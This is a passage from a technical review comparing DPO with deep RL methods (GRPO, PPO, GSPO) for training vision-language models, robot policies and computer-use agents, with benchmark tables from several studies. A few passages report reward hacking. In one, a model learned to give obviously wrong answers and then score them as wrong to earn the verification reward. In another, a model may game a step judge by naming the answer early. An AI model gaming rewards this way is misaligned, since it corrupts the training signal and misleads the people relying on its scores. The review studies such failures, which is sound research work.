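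If a DPO pair contrasts a correct solution with one based on a misreading, training lowers the probability of the whole misread solution, including its correct arithmetic. A pair can target the wrong inference more precisely if both solutions begin with exactly the same words. Those words add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel, so the update starts where the solutions first differ. In practice, a model rarely begins two solutions with identical wording.

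Step-level pairs create this situation on purpose. Both candidates continue the same earlier steps, and only the next step differs. The loss is DPO's, with the earlier steps $s_{<m}$ added to the context:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(s_w)-\rho(s_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(s)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid I,x,s_{<m})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid I,x,s_{<m})}.$$

Deep RL with a reward for the final answer has a similar problem to whole-answer DPO. GRPO gives every token of the misread solution the same negative advantage, including the sound arithmetic. It also rewards the area calculation as much as the correct solution, because both reach the right answer. Sampling many answers helps with the arithmetic, which also appears in correct solutions and gains probability there. It doesn't help with the area calculation unless that method fails on other triangles. Step rewards address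 both problems by scoring each step, but they need a judge that can tell whether the model has read the diagram correctly.

Misreadings are common enough for this to matter, since they accounted for two thirds of the mistakes that the PAPO researchers examined.

### One model, two methods and their combination

The most useful comparison of the two approaches on visual reasoning comes from InternVL3.5. Wang and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter model after SFT and trained it with MPO's extended version of the DPO loss, with GSPO, or with both in that order. In the table below, MMMU contains expert-level questions on many subjects, LogicVista tests logical reasoning, and the other five tests cover mathematics with images.

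| Test | SFT only | MPO | GSPO, one round | GSPO, two rounds | MPO, then GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 68.1 | 71.2 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| MathVista | 74.2 | 75.9 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| MathVision | 46.4 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| MathVerse | 55.8 | 54.8 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| DynaMath | 30.7 | 33.1 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 37.7 |
| WeMath | 46.0 | 47.7 | 48.9 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| LogicVista | 53.9 | 58.6 | 54.8 | 57.0 | 57.3 |
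| **Average** | 53.6 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| **GPU hours** | – | about 300 | about 5,500 | about 11,000 | about 5,800 |

One round of GSPO averaged one point higher than MPO but took about 18 times as many GPU hours. MPO still scored higher on MathVision and LogicVista, even when GSPO ran for two rounds.

MPO followed by GSPO gave the strongest result, beating two rounds of GSPO on every test with about half the computation. A second round of GSPO added only 0.9 points to the first, whereas a round of GSPO after MPO added 4.0. That is slightly more than the 3.7 points GSPO added straight after SFT, so training with MPO first did not reduce the gain from deep RL.

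The 300 GPU hours probably exclude generating MPO's training data, though Wang and colleagues don't state what the hours cover. They used an existing collection of about 200,000 preference pairs, and they write that reusing its answers saved them from having to sample more. GSPO has to generate answers as it trains, so its figure presumably includes the time this takes. Generating the pairs would have to take more than 5,000 GPU hours for MPO to use as much compute as one round of GSPO, and the same pairs can be used to train all nine models in the family. A developer without such a collection would save less compute by choosing MPO over GSPO.

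The training questions differed too. For GSPO, the team selected questions from the same collection if 20% to 80% of their recorded answers were correct, then added newer datasets, for a total of about 70,000 questions. This selection helps a group-based algorithm. If the model being trained had the same success rates, at most 17% of its groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect. Because the questions differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

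The InternVL3.5 comparison also does not measure plain DPO, which worked less well for step-by-step reasoning on InternVL2 than DPO with an added SFT term. Its result therefore supports a preference loss with such a term. The comparison also has no run that applies GSPO before MPO, and none that uses 5,500 GPU hours to generate new pairs for MPO. Small differences on single tests deserve little weight, since the second round of GSPO lowered the MMMU score by 1.8 points while raising the average.

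### The pattern across model sizes

Wang and colleagues repeated the two-stage recipe on models with 1 billion to 241 billion parameters, but they did not run GSPO alone at the other sizes. The scores are averages over the same seven tests. Models whose names end in "A3B" or "A28B" are mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | SFT | After MPO | After MPO and GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.7 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
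| 2B | 38.5 | 41.1 | 50.7 |
| 4B | 49.4 | 52.3 | 57.4 |
| 8B | 53.6 | 56.3 | 60.3 |
| 14B | 54.9 | 56.6 | 62.0 |
| 30B-A3B | 52.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 |
| 38B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 |
| 241B-A28B | 60.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 |

Across all model sizes, MPO added 1.7 to 3.7 points and GSPO added 2.9 to 9.6. GSPO added more than MPO in every model except the 30-billion-parameter one. The gains show no steady trend with size, so the recipe doesn't seem to depend on it.

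The gains from each stage varied by test. On WeMath, GSPO raised the score at all eight sizes, by 10.4 points on average, compared with 2.8 for MPO. On LogicVista, MPO added 3.4 points on average, but the GSPO stage then lowered the score at five sizes, including the largest. These differences could reflect the questions in each dataset as much as the algorithms. Either way, a developer who looks only at mathematics would overestimate how much the GSPO stage improves reasoning in general.

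### Iterative DPO on whole solutions

The preference stage in InternVL3.5 used recorded answers, whereas Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Insight-V*, had the model write new solutions between rounds of DPO. Insight-V uses two models. One writes the reasoning, and the other reads it alongside the image and question, decides how far to trust it, and answers. The researchers included flawed reasoning in the second model's SFT data to teach it to disregard mistakes.

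For each question, the reasoning model wrote 16 solutions. Qwen2.5-72B, a text model, scored all the solutions together, using the question and the correct answer. The researchers paired a preferred solution that scored above 85 with a rejected one that scored around 25. They didn't always reject the worst solution because they feared this would teach the model to avoid a few obvious patterns. They trained on about 15,000 pairs in each of three rounds, with an SFT term in the loss.

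This judge receives the steps but not the image. It could detect that $\tfrac12\times6\times8$ is not a perimeter, but it could detect a misread label only indirectly, when the reading conflicts with the known answer. Its verdict also applies to the whole solution, so DPO still gets no information about where the first mistake occurred.

| Training | MMMU | ChartQA | MathVista | MMStar | Average |
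|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models after SFT | 49.7 | 81.2 | 58.7 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| One round of DPO, RLAIF-V pairs | 49.5 | 81.4 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 62.3 |
| One round of DPO, own solutions | 50.8 | 80.8 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 62.7 |
| Three rounds of DPO, own solutions | 50.2 | 81.5 | 59.9 | 61.5 | 63.3 |

Preference pairs about reasoning helped more than the same number about hallucination, and further rounds brought more improvement, but all the gains were small. More than half of the total improvement came from MMStar, a test of mixed visual skills. SFT and the division into two models had already raised the average from 59.2 to 62.1, so DPO contributed less than the stage before it. LLaVA-NeXT, a weaker starting model, gained more. Its average over seven tests rose from 40.2 to 44.5 with the two-model design and to 47.2 after DPO.

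The same team later gave up DPO. In *Insight-V++*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO's reliance on older data limited what the model could learn, although three rounds of new solutions should have reduced that problem. They now train both models with variants of GRPO. They reward the reasoning model for correct answers and, on video, for finding the right time span or putting shuffled clips back in order. They reward the answering model for judging the quality of the reasoning and for the final answer. The reward for judging reasoning makes up half of the combined score early in training and 30% later, when the researchers introduce worse reasoning that is often too damaged to repair.

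This system raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on six difficult tests from 37.6 to 51.5. The average rose to 53.9 after another cycle in which the reasoning model revised its solutions using the other model's feedback. These gains are far larger than those from iterative DPO, but the system started from a different model and used about a million examples for SFT. The reported results include no version with SFT alone, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 13.9-point increase came from GRPO.

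### Questions that stop teaching the model

In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models with GRPO alone, without examples of reasoning from a stronger model. They used 38,870 questions with checkable answers and gave each of the models' answers a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

During training of the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the share of examples with a non-zero advantage fell from about 40% at the start to under 20% after 256 gradient steps. The model answered the other questions either always correctly or always incorrectly, which made them useless for training.

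To keep training supplied with useful examples, the researchers stored answers that had earned a non-zero advantage and replayed some of them later. The probability of choosing stored answer $j$ is

$$P(j)=\frac{|\hat A_j|^{\alpha}}{\sum_k|\hat A_k|^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the choice favours large advantages. If a group has one correct answer out of eight and $\alpha=1$, training would replay the correct answer seven times as often as any one of the wrong ones. The price is that some of the training answers no longer come from the current model.

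The model also rarely checked its own work, even after RL. The researchers note that RL on text-only mathematics often leads to longer reasoning and self-correction, while RL on images and text seldom does. They therefore followed some finished answers with a prompt to verify, correct or question the answer, and had the model continue. If the new ending was correct, they trained on the whole sequence with an SFT loss. For the triangle, such a prompt could lead the model to recheck the labels and notice that 8 is not opposite the right angle.

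| Model | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU-Pro | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| VL-Rethinker-72B | 80.4 | 63.5 | 44.9 | 55.9 | 68.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 73.9 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 62.4 | 78.2 |

The mathematics scores rose by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the trained model outscored o1, a leading reasoning model when the study began, on two of the tests. The MMMU score rose by only 1.8 points. Results for the smaller version are more mixed. In Dong and colleagues' 2026 comparison, VL-Rethinker-7B scored 46.4 on MathVerse, against 41.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only 42.7 on LogicVista, against 47.9. Scores in such tables often come from different test set-ups, but a lower LogicVista score after RL is also consistent with the InternVL3.5 results.

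The study, which did not test DPO, shows that deep RL can improve visual reasoning without a preference stage. However, plain GRPO was not enough to sustain learning on the study's questions.

### Feedback on single steps

Methods from 2026 are designed to locate the mistake. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined how four vision-language models reasoned about medical images. The earlier the first invalid step occurred, the more likely the final answer was to be wrong. Among wrong answers, an earlier first mistake also tended to be followed by a larger share of further mistakes. This doesn't prove that the first mistake caused the later ones, since a hard image could produce both, but the triangle shows how it could.

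Their method, MRPO, changes GRPO's advantages when the final answer is wrong. For step $k$ of $K$, every token receives

$$\hat A = -e^{\,1-\frac{k-1}{K-1}}\,|A| \;\text{ if the step is invalid}, \qquad \hat A = +|A| \;\text{ if it is valid},$$

where $A$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole answer. For the triangle, assume that the judge compares each step with a model solution, and that adding up the sides is the third step. The table gives the result in multiples of $|A|$.

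| Solution | Reading | Third side | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread image | −2.72 | −1.65 | −1 |
| Wrong inference | +1 | −1.65 | −1 |

If these answers scored below their group's average, GRPO would give all six places an advantage of −1. MRPO applies most of the penalty to the misreading in the first solution and protects the correct reading in the second. It leaves the advantages unchanged when the final answer is right, so the solution that calculates the area would be disadvantaged only through its total reward, which includes the average score of its steps.

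Jung and colleagues trained four models on 13,000 examples, and MRPO gave a higher average than GRPO with each. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, improved over its starting point on four of five tests with unfamiliar kinds of medical image. The share of failures that came early in the reasoning fell from 58.6% to 13.4%. This drop probably overstates the improvement, because GPT-5-mini judged the steps both in training and in the analysis. Human checks showed substantial agreement with its judgements before training, but a model can still learn to produce steps that a particular judge rates highly.

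The judge also depends on an expert explanation for every training question. It accepts a step that agrees with the explanation or helps reach the known answer, and a step can meet the second condition just by naming that answer. A model might exploit this by mentioning several diagnoses early.

Step-level preference pairs can be built without a judge. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) scores a step in a text problem by estimating how often the model reaches the right answer if it continues from there. It keeps a pair only if the logarithms of the two estimates differ by more than 0.4, so one step must be about 1.5 times as likely as the other to lead to a correct answer. For example, a pair qualifies if six of eight continuations succeed after one step and only one of eight after the other, but not if the counts are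 six and five.

They compared this approach with whole-answer DPO and with GRPO, using the same SFT starting point and amount of training data for each. The scores are average accuracies on two sets of mathematics problems, one set of science questions and one set of logic puzzles.

| Text model | DPO | Step-level DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
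| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 |

Training DPO on step-level pairs closed about 90% of the gap between DPO and GRPO on two models and all of it on the third. Much of DPO's disadvantage in long reasoning may therefore come from judging whole answers rather than individual steps. The result doesn't show that step-level DPO needs less computation, because the comparison matched the amount of data rather than computation, and scoring the steps requires generating many extra continuations.

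The same scoring should work with images. If misreading the label usually leads to a wrong perimeter, most continuations from that step will fail, and no judge has to look at the diagram. But for that triangle, continuations from the area calculation would mostly end in 24, so this method would reward a wrong step.

### A smaller comparison on text

*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compared the two methods on school mathematics, using four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows the share of 200 test questions that each model answered correctly.

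| Model size | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| 3B | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 7B | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| 14B | 74.0% | 75.5% |

GRPO's large lead at 7 billion parameters is hard to interpret, because both methods failed badly at 3 billion, doing worse than with the smallest model. The researchers suspect that the settings, which they kept the same for all sizes, were unsuitable. At 14 billion parameters, the two methods differ by three questions. Their training also differed, as DPO learned from about 1,200 ready-made pairs, while GRPO learned from the model's own answers, with separate rewards for correctness and format.

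The study's main claim is that GRPO produces more faithful reasoning than DPO, meaning that the written steps better reflect how the model reached its answer. For the largest model, a judge model rated the reasoning 0.75 out of 1 after GRPO and 0.58 after DPO. But the judge rated coherence and correctness, and a clear and correct explanation can still differ from the process that produced the answer.

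### Does RL add new solutions?

An influential objection to RL is that it may only make a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model's pass@k can rise at $k=1$ and fall at large $k$, as this invented example with two problems shows.

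| Model | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 98% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The study found this pattern in text models for mathematics and programming. For images, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RL on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and tested it on MathVista and MathVision. Again, the original model could solve a wider range of problems than the trained one when given many attempts.

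A model given enough attempts will sometimes reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers removed multiple-choice questions. They also read solutions to eight of the hardest problems, where average accuracy was below 5%. For seven of the eight, both the original and the trained model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. This gives the measure some support, but eight problems are too few to show which model reasons soundly more often.

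The finding fits the mathematics of GRPO, which can reinforce only answers that the policy samples. DPO has the same limit when it trains on the model's own answers, so the finding does not favour DPO. Preference pairs written by a stronger model could in principle supply new solutions, but plain DPO did little to make such answers more likely in the OPA-DPO experiments.

The result isn't necessarily a fixed limit on deep RL, because coverage depends partly on how developers run the training. For example, one of Wu and colleagues' text models solved more competition problems within 32 attempts after training with groups of sixteen answers than with groups of two. A single visual experiment on one geometry dataset also can't represent every way of training.

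It is also hard to tell whether training has made an existing solution more likely or added a new one. Suppose a problem needs four steps, and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so most tests would show no successes. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 50%, the model will solve the problem about once in 16 attempts. The model could already do each step before this training, but it almost never got all four right in the same attempt.

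Developers can also introduce solutions that the model wouldn't sample unprompted, as VL-Rethinker does with added prompts and Insight-V++ does with feedback. Neither study measured pass@k before and after training, so they show how RL might widen a model's range of solutions but don't prove that it does.

Most users need one good answer, so a wide range of possible solutions is useful only if something can pick out the right one. Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, trained a model to answer and then score its own answer, so it could choose among several attempts. Despite its name, the method is a form of GRPO. When the researchers added the two rewards together, the model learned to give an obviously wrong answer and then score it as wrong, which earned the reward for accurate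 scoring. They fixed this by applying the answer reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the scoring reward only to the score tokens. The method raised accuracy by 2.8 points on MathVista and 1.4 on MMMU.

### What would settle the matter

A few more runs would make the InternVL3.5 ablation a proper test of the two methods. All runs should use the same 70,000 questions and include the time spent generating answers in their GPU hours. The most important addition is an iterative version of MPO that uses GSPO's 5,500 GPU hours to write and label new pairs. If it reached an average score of about 60, developers could get the same reasoning ability without deep RL. A run with GSPO first would show whether the order matters or whether any two different stages would work as well.

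Each loss should also have a step-level version, and the same judge should score the steps for both losses. The judge would need to see the image, and the test questions should include some where a wrong method gives the right answer. Final accuracy doesn't show whether a model has learned to read diagrams or become better at algebra, so people could mark the first mistake in a sample of solutions as a misreading or a wrong inference.

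To answer the objection about new solutions, researchers would sample several hundred answers to each question after every training stage and read the reasoning on questions that only one model solves. The questions that the SFT model never solves in those samples are the most informative. If the model reliably solves some of them after GSPO but not after iterative MPO, deep RL has added something that preference training on the same questions did not.

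## Adapting to new environments

Unlike a model reasoning about a geometry diagram, robots and computer-use agents change their surroundings with every action, and a small mistake can lead them into situations that no training example covers. Supporters of deep RL often argue that it helps models adapt to such environments, but "adapting" can mean three different things.

A robot that has learned to put a carrot on a yellow plate copes with unseen conditions if it can do the same on an unfamiliar table without more training. It learns a new task by acting if it works out how to close a drawer from its own attempts and their scores. It keeps its old skills if it can still put the carrot on the plate afterwards. A method can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another. Most of the evidence on unseen conditions and old skills compares deep RL with SFT, not with DPO.

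### Changed rules and unfamiliar streets

*Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used SFT and then PPO to train a vision-language model to act over several turns. At each turn, the model receives an image and text, writes an action and gets a reward. One of the tasks was a card game called Points24.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) adapted this framework to compare PPO with further SFT. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on one version of a task and tested it on another. In their card game, the model has to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always states the current rule. With a jack, 8, 4 and 2, the training rule allows $10+8+4+2=24$. Under the test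 rule that sum is 25, so the model has to find another equation, such as $8\times(11-4\times 2)=24$.

In the second task, the model follows directions through real street scenes. It trains with compass directions, such as "north", and then has to use relative ones, such as "left". The researchers also changed the images between training and testing, from black cards to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

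PPO and SFT started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of computation. The card rows give the percentage of hands solved, and the rows on new directions give the percentage of correct steps.

| Test | Before | After PPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text, new rule | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards shown in images, new rule | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Streets described in text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
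| Streets shown in images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards shown in images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Streets shown in images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

PPO improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. PPO's gains varied widely. The model became good at navigating new cities but still failed about 85% of hands under the new card rule. The new-city scores are consistent with 3, 14 and 2 successes out of 18 routes, so that test was probably small.

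SFT probably collapsed on new directions because the model kept giving old answers such as "north", which are always wrong when only "left" and "right" are accepted. With card images, SFT did worse than PPO even under the training rule, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix this.

Unlike in a single-answer test, the model could also try again after a checker commented on each attempt. In the text version of the card game, PPO raised accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one. Part of what carried over to the new rule may therefore be skill at revising an answer.

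PPO also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without initial SFT, the model's output rambled and PPO could not improve the model. After too much SFT, PPO could not restore the model's performance under the new rule.

Chu and colleagues did not test DPO, so their results do not show that PPO adapts better than DPO. DPO learns from bad answers as well as good ones, so it may not share SFT's failures.

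### Preferences between trajectories

Robots allow a more direct comparison of DPO and deep RL. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with about 7 billion parameters, receives a camera image and an instruction and outputs a movement. It divides the range of each dimension of the movement into 256 intervals and gives each interval its own token. The model therefore assigns a probability to a robot command as a language model does to a sentence, and both DPO and deep RL can change that probability.

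A trajectory $\zeta$ is the whole sequence of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$ in one attempt at an instruction $q$. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, apply DPO to a pair of trajectories, a better one $\zeta_w$ and a worse one $\zeta_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(\zeta_w)-\rho(\zeta_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(\zeta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid o_t,q)}.$$

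The probability of a trajectory also depends on the environment, for instance on how likely the carrot is to slip. But the environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever model chose it, so these factors cancel in the ratio, which can be computed without knowing them.

Small changes in the probability of each action compound over a trajectory. If training makes each of the 40 actions in the successful trajectory 5% more likely, the log-ratio is $40\times\log 1.05\approx 1.95$, and the policy becomes about seven times as likely to choose that sequence when it sees the same images.

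Like DPO applied to whole solutions, the loss discourages a good grasp if the robot later drops the carrot. The two trajectories should also begin from the same state, as Zhang and colleagues specify. Otherwise, the normalisers in DPO's derivation don't cancel, and the loss may reward an easy start instead of good actions.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO on one robot model

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared all three algorithms on OpenVLA. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. The published model did poorly at this, so the researchers first trained it on 140 demonstrations. The simulator then gave a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

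PPO performed best, beating trajectory-level DPO and consistently beating GRPO, including a version of GRPO that started every trajectory in a group from the same state. The paper shows these results only as learning curves from two runs per method, so the exact size of the gap is hard to state.

The researchers present their explanations as hypotheses. In robotics, each action changes the state that the next one starts from, which may make GRPO's comparison with the group unreliable. PPO's value model can raise its estimate once the carrot is in the gripper and lower it if the robot drops the carrot.

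They give two possible reasons for DPO's result. One is that the rewards were sparse. A robot that releases the carrot just beside the plate gets no more reward than one that carries it in the wrong direction, so the reward can't be used to rank these two failures. The other is that as the policy changes, it reaches states that the recorded trajectories don't cover.

Neither reason is a fault in the DPO loss itself, since developers could rank trajectories with a more detailed score and collect new ones with iterative DPO. Liu and colleagues left out GRAPE's detailed scores so that every algorithm would learn from the same reward. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes the part of GRAPE that deals with sparse rewards. Liu and colleagues also note that pairs with a common starting state are hard to obtain for robots, and they inferred their preferences from the rewards. If their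 pairs began from different states, DPO would have been at a further disadvantage.

The study also adapted PPO more than the other two. It added a small network to the policy instead of using a separate value model. A separate model earned similar rewards but used 83% more memory and trained 35% more slowly. With the small network, the main PPO runs took about 42 hours on one A100 GPU. PPO on a robot model can therefore need much less memory and computing time than the usual setup with four large networks, at least when a simulator provides the reward.

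The result is good evidence for PPO when rewards are sparse and a simulator is available. It comes from only one kind of task, with two runs per method and no physical robot.

### Better scores for trajectory preferences

GRAPE is the main positive case for trajectory preferences. Zhang and colleagues considered PPO impractical for robots because it needs many new trajectories and an explicit reward. Their method starts with OpenVLA after SFT. A vision-language model divides each task into stages, such as grasping and placing, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage. The score of a trajectory is

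$$R(\zeta)=\lambda_1\log\pi(\zeta)+\lambda_2\prod_{i=1}^{S}e^{-C_i}+\lambda_3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{success}],$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of stage $i$ and the $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term. The first term favours trajectories that the model already finds likely.

The costs can rank failures that get the same success signal. If two failed attempts both have a grasping cost of 0.2 but placing costs of 0.3 and 2, the middle term is $e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61$ for the near miss and $e^{-2.2}\approx 0.11$ for the other. GRAPE is a form of iterative DPO because, in each round, the current model attempts the tasks and GRAPE pairs the highest-scoring trajectories with the lowest-scoring ones.

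An ablation in simulation supports the idea that sparse rewards hold DPO back. When the researchers paired a random success with a random failure, the trained model succeeded in 34.6% of attempts. Ranking by the full score raised this to 43.1%. Removing only the stage costs gave 36.8%, and removing only the success term gave 34.4%, so the stage costs can't replace the success term.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 300 trials on a physical robot, covering familiar tasks and five kinds of unfamiliar condition. The average success rate was 32.3% after SFT, 39.3% after DPO on single steps and 50.3% after GRAPE. In the text experiments of Xiong and colleagues, however, step-level pairs worked better than pairs of whole answers. The labels may explain the difference. Xiong and colleagues scored steps by their outcomes, while Zhang and colleagues attribute step-wise DPO's weaker result to noise in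 the individual steps.

Changing the cost functions changes what the robot learns. A version of GRAPE that emphasised safety reduced the collision rate on the physical robot from 53.3% to 29.8%. One that emphasised efficiency needed fewer steps than the SFT model (126 against 142), but its collision rate rose to 58.5%.

GRAPE was never compared with PPO, and its advantages over PPO are smaller than they first seem. Like PPO, it has to collect new trajectories in each round, and a developer who has written GRAPE's cost functions could use them as a reward for PPO.

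### Later comparisons of PPO and GRPO

More recent work mostly does not use DPO. In *RLinf-VLA*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of OpenVLA on 25 simulated pick-and-place tasks. The second, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs several actions at a time. The table shows success rates in training conditions and with unfamiliar images, instructions or positions.

| Model | Training | Training conditions | Unseen conditions |
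|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Before RL | 53.9% | 39.1% |
| OpenVLA | GRPO | 84.4% | 75.2% |
| OpenVLA | PPO | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Before RL | 28.1% | 18.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | GRPO | 94.1% | 60.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | PPO | 97.7% | 77.1% |

PPO performed best in every case, but not always because it adapted better to new conditions. With OpenVLA, PPO lost 15% of its success rate in unseen conditions and GRPO lost 11%, so PPO's lead came from learning the task better in the first place. With OpenVLA-OFT, PPO lost 21% and GRPO lost 36%, which suggests that PPO generalised better.

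GRPO also worked far better in Zang and colleagues' study than in Liu and colleagues'. On a separate set of 130 tasks, it raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 42.1% to 98.1%. Zang and colleagues had adapted it to robots by ignoring actions after a task was complete, adjusting for the length of each trajectory and discarding groups in which every attempt had the same result. In one setting, training collapsed when these groups were kept. The two studies share researchers, so they are not fully independent evidence for PPO.

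*D-VLA* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the algorithms on a different robot model, $\pi_{0.5}$, using three software systems. All runs started from the same SFT checkpoint and lasted 300 training iterations.

| Software | Success, GRPO | Success, PPO | Simulated steps per second, GRPO | Simulated steps per second, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLinf | 58.8% | 73.7% | 230 | 175 |
| RL-VLA³ | 63.8% | 80.0% | 265 | 180 |
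| D-VLA | 78.7% | 86.3% | 307 | 184 |

PPO's success rate was again higher, by 8 to 16 percentage points. But GRPO ran 31% to 67% more simulated steps per second, and PPO made two passes over each batch where GRPO made one, so the gap might be smaller if both had equal training time. GRPO's success rate also differed by 20 points between software systems, more than the gap between the algorithms in any row. These figures come from one task and measure success during training, so they show how well each algorithm learns but not how well it copes with new conditions.

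Deep RL doesn't outperform DPO for every agent. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DPO and GRPO for training a planner, whose plans guide a separate policy. The success rate was 0.21 with DPO and 0.18 with GRPO, which left nine more instructions unsolved. The paper suggests that pairwise preferences suit the choice between plans. The gap is small, but choosing a plan is more like answering a question than moving a robot arm, so PPO's advantage in robotics may not apply to it.

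### How PPO copes with unseen conditions

Liu and colleagues' best-known result comes from a separate experiment that compares PPO only with SFT. They trained the SFT models on up to 64,000 demonstrations, but performance stopped improving at about 16,000. PPO did 42.6% better than the best SFT model on unseen objects and tables.

PPO also did better in the training conditions, so part of that lead has nothing to do with unseen conditions. The relative drop in success is therefore more informative. The table gives each method's success rates and its relative drop from training conditions.

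| Test | SFT | PPO | Drop, SFT | Drop, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Visual changes (average of five) | 64.2% | 76.6% | 18% | 18% |
| Unseen objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 42% | 24% |
| Reworded instructions | 67.2% | 89.1% | 14% | 5% |
| New starting pose of the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% | 57% | 15% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 63% | 21% |

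PPO's success rate stayed higher in all five tests of visual changes, such as a new table or a texture laid over the image, but PPO was no more robust to these changes. Its advantage was greatest in tests that changed where things were. One reason is that errors accumulate. If a robot makes a mistake on 1% of steps and can never recover, it completes a 40-step task 67% of the time and an 80-step task only 45%. The demonstrations came from a motion planner, which follows efficient paths, so they probably contained few recoveries. During PPO training, the robot made its own mistakes and could earn a reward by correcting them.

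The researchers' examples fit this explanation. When the object moved, the SFT model kept moving towards the old position, while the PPO model adjusted. But the experiment doesn't show that only deep RL can teach recovery. Demonstrations that include mistakes and corrections might help SFT too, and trajectory pairs could contrast an attempt that recovers with one that doesn't.

PPO can also make a robot much more successful without greatly changing how it interprets images or instructions. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies models that start with random movements and refine them in several steps. Small modules in these models adjust the computation according to the refinement step, and receive neither the image nor the instruction. On one set of tasks, PPO raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 42.2% to 89.1%. When the researchers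 kept PPO's changes to these modules and undid the rest, the model still reached 87.5%. In GR00T N1.5, another robot model, the modules accounted for much less of the gain.

Moving from simulation to a physical robot is a harder test, and there is little evidence on it so far. Zang and colleagues trained a model to close a drawer, first with SFT and then with RL in simulation. Each version succeeded in eight of ten physical trials, although the RL version pushed the drawer more directly.

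### Agents that use a computer

Computer-use agents read a screen and respond with clicks and keystrokes. Two generations of one such agent, UI-TARS, used different training methods. *UI-TARS* (2025) describes the first, which practises on tasks and makes many mistakes. The developers pair each wrong action with a corrected one and train the agent on these pairs with DPO, using the SFT agent as the reference model.

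Suppose the agent has edited a document and clicks "Discard" instead of "Save". The preference pair contrasts those two clicks at the same point in the task, so training doesn't discourage the correct edits that came before. The agent learns exactly what to do on that screen, if a person or an automated system can supply the correction. The pair contains no direct information about what happens many steps later.

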